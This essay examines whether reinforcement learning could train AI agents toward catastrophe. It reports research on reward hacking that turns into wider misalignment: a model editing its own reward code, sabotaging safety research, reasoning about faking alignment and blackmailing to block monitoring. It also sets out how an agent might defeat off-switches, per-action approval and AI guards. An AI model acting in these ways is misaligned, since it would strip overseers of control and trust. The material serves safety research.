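1. **Modelling how reward is produced.** Cohen's agent has to distinguish the box from the camera. Marklund and colleagues give their agent its objective directly, and Carlsmith's agents could have any goal that power would help them achieve.
2. **Planning over long horizons.** All three arguments need this. Taking control of a camera costs a lot at first and pays off only later, and the same is true of most ways of gaining power.
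3. **Seeking information deliberately.** Cohen's agent has to run an experiment. The theorem skips this step by assuming complete knowledge of the environment, but a real agent would have to acquire that knowledge somehow.
4. **Understanding its own situation.** For Cohen's and Carlsmith's arguments, the agent has to know that people can switch it off and what it would gain by preventing them. In the theorem, this is part of knowing the environment.
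5. **Acting through channels rich enough to matter.** All three arguments need this too. Chess moves are hardly enough, but writing software or persuading people might be.
6. **Defeating attempts to stop it.** Cohen's and Carlsmith's arguments both require this. The theorem's formal catastrophe doesn't always, since a blackout could happen before anyone tried to intervene, but permanent harm to humanity almost certainly would.

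Cohen gives two reasons to doubt that an off-switch would make the last item very hard. The agent could start a second program to protect the reward channel, so switching off the original would achieve nothing. It could also avoid doing anything suspicious until people were powerless to stop it. For the same reason, he doubts that having a person approve every action would help much.

He doesn't trust other AI systems to act as guards either. If the guards are also advanced reward maximizers, the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument depends on the guards satisfying the same assumptions. A guard with a short horizon, or one that only imitated a careful human inspector, might turn the offer down.

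### Thorstad's objection

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that mathematical results about power-seeking prove much less than the case for catastrophe needs. He separates three claims: power may help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may pursue power to some extent, and it may pursue power so strongly that humanity permanently loses control. Only the third describes a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

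One of his main targets is a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it shows that if we shuffle rewards among the possible states, most of the resulting reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can shut down or settle permanently in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these four states at random, shutdown is the best choice only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents would therefore tend to resist shutdown, and conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

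Thorstad replies that designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Most ways of shuffling a good person's values would also favour harming an old lady over helping her, but this is no evidence of what a good person will do.

He also shows how fragile the count is by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and three remain outside it, a random assignment of rewards puts the best state in Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland, so adding one would be an easy solution to the problem. But if a sensible agent would treat the dream states as much the same, that prediction is wrong, and counting states was never good evidence about how agents treat shutdown.

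An earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar weakness. Their agent strips resources from regions of the universe that it values less to improve regions that it values more. Thorstad points out that designers could give the region containing humanity a high value. He also objects that such arguments assume an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, but model its thinking so simply that they leave little room for moral understanding or motivation.

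These criticisms work well against arguments that count reward functions, but they have less force against Cohen's. He describes one particular goal, control of the reward signal, and gives a reason for pursuing it without limit. Understanding human morality wouldn't restrain a pure reward maximizer, which would use that understanding mainly to predict how people will react. Thorstad's bank example does show, though, that Cohen's argument requires an agent with no other values strong enough to hold it back. A network that training has given several competing motives might behave more like Thorstad.

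The theorem by Marklund and colleagues also answers part of the objection. It concerns catastrophic results (in their formal sense) rather than a general preference for power, and it accounts for designers through the amount of information they would have to provide. But it still assumes a perfect maximizer, and its claim that safe objectives are hard to specify depends on how rare and varied acceptable outcomes are.

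### Short horizons and limited capability

An agent that cares only about the next few rewards has little reason to take over the world. By the arithmetic above, an agent with five steps left should run the test only if it thinks the camera hypothesis is at least 30 per cent likely. Cohen accepts this, and told Hear This Idea that he found it hard to imagine an agent doing great harm if it optimized reward over only an hour. But the agent might be able to prevent its episode from ending on schedule. If it could do so within an hour and a half, the planned limit might not hold. A safe limit therefore depends on both how long the agent would take to extend its episode and how long it would take to seize power.

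An agent with a short horizon can still learn from every earlier episode while trying to maximize reward only in the current one. Training language models on mathematics questions already works roughly like this, because an answer gets no credit for rewards on later questions. But developers who want agents to manage long projects have a reason to lengthen the episodes, and Cohen expects many people to want agents that plan for the long term.

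Limiting the agent's capability is the other option. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than uninformed behaviour if the agent optimizes it gently. In their version, a penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. They call the result Goldilocks' Law, because too little optimization achieves nothing and too much causes a catastrophe. The theorem shows that, under a mild condition, a suitable proxy and amount of optimization exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. A developer who sees results improve with more optimization may not know how soon they will start to get worse.

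Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting people correct the proxy while the agent works. The agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, so its designers wouldn't have to foresee everything at the start. But this would make the agent more like Cohen's, because it would learn its goal from a signal that it might be able to control. Freezing the agent's objective and weights would make the experiment Cohen describes harder, but the designers would again have to specify a safe objective in advance. A short horizon or a limit on capability would reduce both dangers, but would also make the agent less useful.

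## Can model-free training produce a network that plans?

All three arguments for catastrophe apply only to agents that plan far ahead. Policy-gradient training reinforces actions that led to high reward, which sounds more like forming habits than making plans. If it could produce only habits, the arguments wouldn't apply to the networks it trains.

### The case for habits

Ashton and Franklin (2025) put the sceptical view in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They compare model-free agents to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and model-based agents to the slow, deliberate "System 2". Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and the agent looks up what to do in its current situation, reacting "without anticipatory modelling". They still argue that an agent can act with intent, even in the legal sense, without planning,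 much as people do when they act out of habit.

This description fits a table of logits exactly. Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor has learned to go right from every square, and someone swaps the charger and the ditch. A planner that knew about the swap would go left at once. The table has no entry for where the charger is, so the robot keeps walking into the ditch until further training changes its logits.

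In a large network, though, "looking up" an action means running a computation with many steps, and that computation could include learning or planning.

### A bandit whose arms swap

A *two-armed bandit* is a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the better arm pays 1 on 80 per cent of pulls and the worse arm on 20 per cent. We train a network with no memory and no input, which amounts to two logits, on a machine whose left arm is always better. REINFORCE raises the probability of "left" to, say, 0.999. Then we swap the arms. If we freeze the weights, the network keeps choosing left 99.9 per cent of the time. If training continues, it recovers only slowly, because it rarely tries the other arm.

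Now we use the same algorithm to train a *recurrent* network, which has a memory that carries information from each pull to the next. Its input is its previous choice and the reward that followed. During training, there is a 2 per cent chance that the arms swap before each pull. A network without a memory can average only 0.50 per pull on this machine, because each arm is the better one half the time. A network that uses the history can do better, and Bayes' theorem gives the ideal rule. After a long winning run on the left arm, it works out like this:

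| Losses in a row on the left arm | Chance that the right arm is now better | Best next pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Left |
| 1 | 11% | Left |
| 2 | 35% | Left |
| 3 | 67% | Right |

After three losses, pulling right earns 0.60 on average and pulling left earns 0.40. REINFORCE therefore tends to make "right" more probable after such histories. If training works well, the network will switch arms after about three losses even when we freeze its weights, because its memory records the losses.

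The example works only if the designer gives the network the reward, or something that reveals it, as an input and includes swaps in training. Without swaps, the recurrent network could do perfectly well by always pulling left.

In 2016, two groups independently trained recurrent networks to learn in this way. Duan and colleagues used TRPO, PPO's predecessor, and called their approach RL² because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network to carry out a fast one. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a critic.

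Switching after three losses may not show planning, since a simple counter would do the same. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, using a two-step task. Each first choice usually leads to one place but occasionally to another, and the agent may receive a reward at the place it reaches. Suppose an unusual transition leads to a reward. An agent that repeats whatever worked will make the same first choice again, whereas one that takes the usual transitions into account will make the other choice, because it leads to the rewarded place more reliably. The trained network behaved like the second agent, although its training was model-free.

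### Planning-like behaviour in Sokoban

The two-step task is so small that a network might still solve it with a few memorized rules. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) wanted a more comprehensive test, and their main example was the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

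Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. The main version has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure.

Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour they would expect from a planner. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a network with built-in machinery for simulating moves. Although the DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. The waiting result is the strongest evidence of planning, because the board doesn't change during the wait and a fixed reflex would gain nothing from it.

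A large enough collection of rules of thumb might still produce all of this behaviour, so researchers had to look inside the network to rule that out.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC and examined it with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

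On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms, the box probe scored about 0.93 for each direction using the middle layer's activity for a three-by-three patch of squares. A probe given only the contents of the same patch scored about 0.4. The network's activity therefore contained information about future pushes that a simple classifier couldn't get from the nearby squares. On a map of the whole board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

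The routes also changed as the network computed, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. The network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent was forced to wait for five steps, the routes became better predictions over those steps of what it did afterward. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list, with one entry for each upcoming action. Probes for such a list did poorly, so the plan seems to be more like a map with arrows.

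The network can look many steps ahead. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that a probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened, in levels limited to 120 steps.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The planned routes grew by about 2.0 squares per step during circles, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other episodes. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Training probably reinforced stalling because it gave the network time to improve its plan before making a move it couldn't undo.

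### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

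| Route that the researchers changed | Agent took the long route, using the probes' patterns | Agent took the long route, using random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. In the examples the researchers show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on standard difficult levels. Their intervention made a box go in the chosen direction 49 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5 per cent of the time. The intervention seemed to fail mainly when the new push would have left the box stuck, as one would expect if the network was checking consequences.

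The two groups disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues thought that its procedure resembled a search from both ends, with evaluation along the way. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it scored several plans and picked the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) largely explains how the 2024 network forms its plan. It reports that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory hold parts of paths. A channel for "box moves right", for example, is active on the squares from which a box will go right. The network's weights spread this activity to the next square in the same direction, so they encode where a push will take the box. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger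 one suppresses the other.

Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 58 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the other 37 channels. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately. Model-free training had therefore produced a partial model of the environment and a procedure that uses it to choose moves. Partial routes compete as they grow, which may be why Taufeeque and colleagues had found no comparison of finished plans.

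Whether the DRC plans depends on the definition of planning. Some definitions require an explicit model of the environment, which the DRC doesn't have. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use the result to guide what it does. This looser definition is the relevant one for catastrophe, because a planner's danger comes from its ability to choose actions for their distant effects.

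All three groups trained their Sokoban networks with IMPALA, not PPO or GRPO. IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm that collects experience on many machines at once. Its policy update has the same form as REINFORCE with a critic as the baseline, plus a correction for data from slightly older policies. Guez and colleagues also trained DRCs successfully with another actor-critic algorithm, A3C. The results are therefore direct evidence about policy gradients in general, and there is no obvious reason why PPO couldn't train a similar planner.

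### Planning in writing

A language model can also plan by writing, using its own text as memory. A longer answer gives the model more steps of computation, much as waiting does for the DRC.

Suppose a model has to free disk space on a server. It writes that it could delete the old backups, notes that one of them is the only copy of a customer database, and decides to compress the log files instead. The text contains two possible plans, a predicted consequence and a choice between the plans. If this attempt scores above its group's average, GRPO raises the probability of all those tokens, and so reinforces planning even though the algorithm itself never plans.

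A language model doesn't have to discover planning by trial and error, because its pretraining text already contains plenty of written reasoning. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's ability to revise its plans with the self-correction in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

Written reasoning makes the first two parts of their definition easy to check, because anyone can read the options and the predictions. It is harder to tell whether the plan guides the action, since a model might settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that supports it. As in Sokoban, researchers can test this by changing the plan, in this case by editing the text, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A model could also plan partly in its internal activity, as the DRC does, and then the text would show only part of the plan.

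### Small worlds

Sokoban is a very favourable setting for planning because the whole board is visible, every push has a predictable result, and the agent has no opponent. The DRC's grid-shaped memory also suits a game in which each square is affected mainly by its neighbours. A recurrent network without that layout solved only 74 per cent of levels after the same amount of training, and it didn't show the same improvement with extra waiting time. Evidently, a memory and a policy-gradient algorithm don't guarantee a good planner.

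Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC that played a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a different type of Sokoban network that had no recurrent memory. They still regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The DRC's planning also weakens on larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that worked only on boards of the original size. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions than its training levels. But in the 2025 study, increasing the weights that extend paths to 1.4 times their original values allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. At least some of the failures may therefore have happened because long plans faded, even though the procedure for building them still worked.

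A network that plans doesn't necessarily plan to maximize reward. The DRC's training slightly penalized every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity representing a path didn't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect the box to the target. The researchers were able to exploit this to make it take the longer one.

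## How could a policy learn a catastrophe it has never tried?

Even a network that can plan gets its aims and habits from training, and a policy-gradient update uses evidence only from actions the agent sampled. No developer will reward a model for thousands of successful world takeovers, so training can't select for takeovers the way it selected for good moves in Dota 2. This is probably the strongest reason to think policy gradients are safe.

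### The exploration argument

Suppose a model would attempt a takeover in one in a billion answers. A training run the size of R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million answers, would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including an attempt. That attempt would almost certainly fail, because the model would have had no practice, and a failed attempt would get no reward. If it succeeded, the catastrophe would have come from abilities the model already had, not from the reinforcement of earlier takeovers. In the theorems' terms, the starting policy has almost no coverage of successful takeovers.

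In 2022, Alex Turner argued that if theorems guaranteeing convergence to the best policy applied to people, anyone would become addicted to a drug that was rewarding enough, even if it was on the other side of the world. The learning procedure would pass the drug's high value back, one step at a time, to wherever the person was. But people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

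The convergence theorem that Agarwal and colleagues proved for tabular softmax policies assumes exact gradients, which include the effect of every action the policy might take. A real agent learns from a limited sample of actions, and developers can keep the worst ones out of it. In Turner's example, pressing a button delivers reward, but if the agent never presses it early in training, no update reinforces pressing it.

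But the missing exploration also removes a guarantee of good behaviour, because the theorems don't show whether the policy will act well or badly in situations that training never visits.

A new plan can also be made up of familiar steps. The DRC solved Sokoban levels that it had never seen, so it pushed boxes in sequences that no update had rewarded. A takeover would consist largely of tasks such as writing software, raising money, persuading people and concealing mistakes, and a developer might reward a model for several of these separately. The exploration argument rules out learning to take over through repeated takeovers, but it doesn't rule out a policy that combines practised skills to pursue a purpose carried over from other situations.

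### How an update reaches unseen situations

A small calculation shows how this transfer can happen. A hypothetical policy adds up weights for the features of its situation, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into the probability that it cheats. One weight applies when a check can be fooled, another when the task is programming, and a third when people could get badly hurt.

The policy trains only on programming tasks with checks that can be fooled. Nobody could get hurt in these tasks, so the updates change only the first two weights, by equal amounts. The last column of the table gives the probability of cheating in a situation that never occurs in training, where a check can be fooled, the task isn't programming and people could get badly hurt.

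| Stage | Weights | Cheating in training | Cheating in the unseen situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, −6 | 50% | 0.25% |
| After training that rewards cheating | 3, 3, −6 | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| After training that rewards honesty | −3, −3, −6 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Rewarding harmless cheating makes harmful cheating about 19 times as likely, although the policy never tried it and so received no reward for or against it. Rewarding honesty makes harmful cheating less likely. If training had changed only the weight for programming, the probability of harmful cheating (last column) would have stayed at 0.25 per cent.

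The result therefore depends on which features the network uses in both situations. Nobody chooses those features in a real network, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin, and this was the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode.

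The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It could hardly have practised this in training, where there was nowhere to go beyond the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication.

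The success rate alone can suggest that an agent is partly pursuing the coin when it may not be. In a further version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could easily have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of mistaken goal. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had evidently learned more about the colour than the shape. Another agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent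 tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, even though the delay reduced its discounted return.

The keys are the most worrying case for the arguments about catastrophe, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for many tasks. A policy rewarded in training for using them might keep seeking them when they no longer serve the task. But collecting a few spare keys is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that the tendency would be strong enough to matter in a more capable agent.

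A goal can misgeneralize in this way only if training is varied enough to produce skills that work in new settings and if some other goal fits the training rewards about as well as the intended one. The other goal has an advantage if it is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the replication, agents that had seen coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could cope with coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

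A developer can't put real takeover opportunities into 2 per cent of training episodes. Simulated ones might have the same effect, provided the model treats them like real ones.

### Would most unseen goals favour power?

CoinRun shows that several goals can fit the same rewards. Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli studied what follows when goals can vary like this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Turner's earlier theorem, which Thorstad criticized, applied only to optimal policies. The new theorem applies to any *retargetable* procedure, which is roughly one whose outcomes we can change by changing its parameters, such as the reward function.

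Let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in the set $B$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and let $A$ be a smaller set. Suppose that whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, there are $n$ suitably distinct ways of shuffling $\theta$ that make $B$ more likely than $A$. Then, among all the shuffled versions of $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many make $B$ more likely as make $A$ more likely.

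As in the earlier theorem, if $A$ is shutdown and $B$ contains three other states, at least three times as many reward functions favour $B$ as favour $A$. But the agent no longer has to be optimal. The result would still hold if it chose the best-rewarded outcome 70 per cent of the time and picked at random otherwise.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. If an algorithm never gets out of the first room, changing the rewards in later rooms doesn't affect the policy it learns, so nobody can retarget it towards those rooms and the theorem doesn't apply. If the algorithm explores well, most ways of placing rewards around the game will teach it to leave the first room, because most of the things worth reaching are elsewhere. For direct training, this agrees with the exploration argument. A reward for world domination would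 have little effect on an algorithm that never finds out how to get that reward.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied the next step, from training to new situations, in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They define the *training-compatible goal set* as every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received. For the CoinRun agent, this set would include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that training gives the agent a goal from this set, and consider a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under their simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

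Training fixes the values of the outcomes it covers and leaves the others free. If shutdown is one of many outcomes that never came up in training, and their values are assigned at random, shutdown is unlikely to have the highest value. This holds even if the agent has never practiced resisting shutdown, which gives a precise account of how a policy could do something dangerous that it had never tried.

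The argument is only as strong as its assumption that the unseen values are close to random. Thorstad's complaint about shuffled rewards applies here too. The CoinRun agent learned to go right because that was easier to learn than finding the coin, and a language model's pretraining also makes some goals much more likely than others. A developer might also train a model to treat every shutdown as acceptable. We can't tell which goal a network will learn by counting the compatible ones, but for language models there is now some direct evidence.

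### From small cheats to larger ones

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether minor specification gaming could lead to reward tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. They then tested it on a task it hadn't been trained on, where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

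The model edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of these it also changed the tests, which would have made the edit harder to notice. A version that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials.

Critics point out that the model tampered in only 0.14 per cent of trials, even after a series of tasks designed to encourage tampering, and that the starting model had learned to be helpful but not to be harmless. Those who are concerned point out that the rate was zero before those tasks. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, since a model with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 would have tampered only about once in 32,768 trials.

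The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tendency can spread to an act the model has never tried, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary training. Denison and colleagues also found that training the model to stop gaming the earlier tasks reduced the tampering without eliminating it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as exiting the program before the tests could fail. This information was either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked.

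At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

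Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misalignment remained in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked through several steps. As in other cases, the training had less effect in situations it didn't cover.

The researchers made cheating easier than normal by telling the model about the tricks and choosing environments where they worked, but they did not reward the sabotage. For a model with software access, sabotaging oversight also takes capabilities much closer to those needed for a catastrophe than running past a coin does.

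### How strong is the spread?

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. They trained Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using a prompt that described the available ways to cheat. After 24 updates, the runs that learned to cheat were doing so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

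The researchers measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its owners from installing a system to monitor it. In the other, the model worked for a trading firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could frame a colleague. The combined measure of misalignment rose in runs where the model had learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did.

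Results with other open models have been less consistent. Some models in the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to cheat reliably but became broadly misaligned only in certain runs, and mostly on the two staged scenarios. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on many kinds of exploitable programming tasks without first telling them about any tricks. Both models also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no sign of wider misalignment, so they seemed to have learned a collection of tricks rather than a bad character.

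These differences might come from the models, the variety of the tasks, or the documents about cheating, which could have led the model to associate cheating with villainy. The training may also have been too weak. Whatever the explanation, learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broad misalignment.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, supports a similarly limited conclusion. It used reinforcement learning to train language models in four "vulnerability games", without instructing them to exploit the flaws. The models often learned to do so anyway:

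- They behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests.
- They copied text to raise their score on an automatic measure of quality.
- They claimed too much confidence in their own answers.
- They changed a score that the environment had left open to editing.

Some of these strategies transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Student models trained to imitate an exploitative model could pick up its habits, and in several cases the habits were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only the usual scores could miss the change. The loopholes were built into the games, so the results don't show how often similar ones occur in commercial training.

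Sometimes a model has learned to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating introduced in earlier training can become severe during reinforcement learning, even in otherwise weak models, and that it spreads to unfamiliar kinds of task. The exploration argument is weakest in this case. A base model may already be reasonably likely to cheat in small ways, so training can reinforce that cheating quickly, and other behaviors associated with it may follow.

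### Changing the direction of the spread

One of the most effective remedies in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study was *inoculation prompting*, which meant adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because cheating with permission fits a cooperative model, whereas cheating against the developer's wishes fits an untrustworthy one. The update can strengthen different features even when the rewarded actions are the same.

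The method also worked for Jose and Stastny. Their models cheated but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that an earlier open replication found no measurable benefit, so the method isn't reliable in every setting.

They also tried teaching the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to express that view even when challenged. After GRPO, the four runs with these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them. Some of the misalignment had appeared before GRPO began, but most of the increase came afterwards.

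In a separate test, the documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and the model did adopt that preference once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can undo an old one. They studied only one model and one training environment, but the failure to undo the old association shows that a developer can't safely use the opinions a model expresses to infer how it will generalize.

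Good conduct can also spread. In experiments at OpenAI described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and willingness to accept correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on 3.

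In a narrower version of the experiment, the special 5 per cent contained only conversations about health, and the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that tempted it to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though nothing in that 5 per cent had rewarded honest programming.

The reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. Refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests, but they can't explain the gains, because the model still improved on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

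The good habits seemed to last when the researchers fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether the special data or reinforcement learning in general provided the protection. The researchers were testing models from their own company, OpenAI, and they don't name the algorithm.

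These results weaken any argument that reinforcement learning must push a model towards catastrophe, but they are less useful as a guarantee that it won't. A score of 0.400 for avoiding cheating is a large improvement but still far from reliable, and one failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. How a model generalizes seems to depend a good deal on what developers reward and how they present the task, so they have some control over it if they notice the loopholes in time.

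### Catastrophes that punishment doesn't stop

If an agent can't learn to cause a catastrophe without trying it, it also can't learn from experience to avoid one without trying it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Trial without Error*, using Atari games in which they labelled certain harmless events as catastrophes. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.

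They penalized the agent for doing this by more than it could earn in an entire game. One might expect a few mistakes followed by none. In fact the rate fell to a low level and then stayed there. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained agent attempted the forbidden move, with a separate program blocking the attempts. The agent used A3C, an actor-critic algorithm, and they varied whether it kept learning and whether it chose moves at random or always took the most probable one:

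| Weights | Choice of move | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Still changing | Random, using the policy's probabilities | 12 |
| Still changing | Always the most probable | 79 |
| Frozen | Random, using the policy's probabilities | 3 |
| Frozen | Always the most probable | 0 |

The main cause of the attempts was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later updates overwrite what a network learned earlier. Random choices explain only a few of them. Once the agent has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no examples of what happens there. Updates from the rest of the game keep changing the shared weights and eventually erase what it learned. The trained agent's probability of making the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. After forgetting, the agent had to make the mistake again to relearn the penalty.

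Saunders and colleagues got better results by blocking dangerous actions before they happened. A person watched for about four hours, and a second network, the blocker, learned to imitate the person's decisions. This prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. It was less successful in *Road Runner*, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, at the top corner of the screen, that the blocker failed to recognize. Correcting mistakes in the blocker's training data reduced deaths to a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

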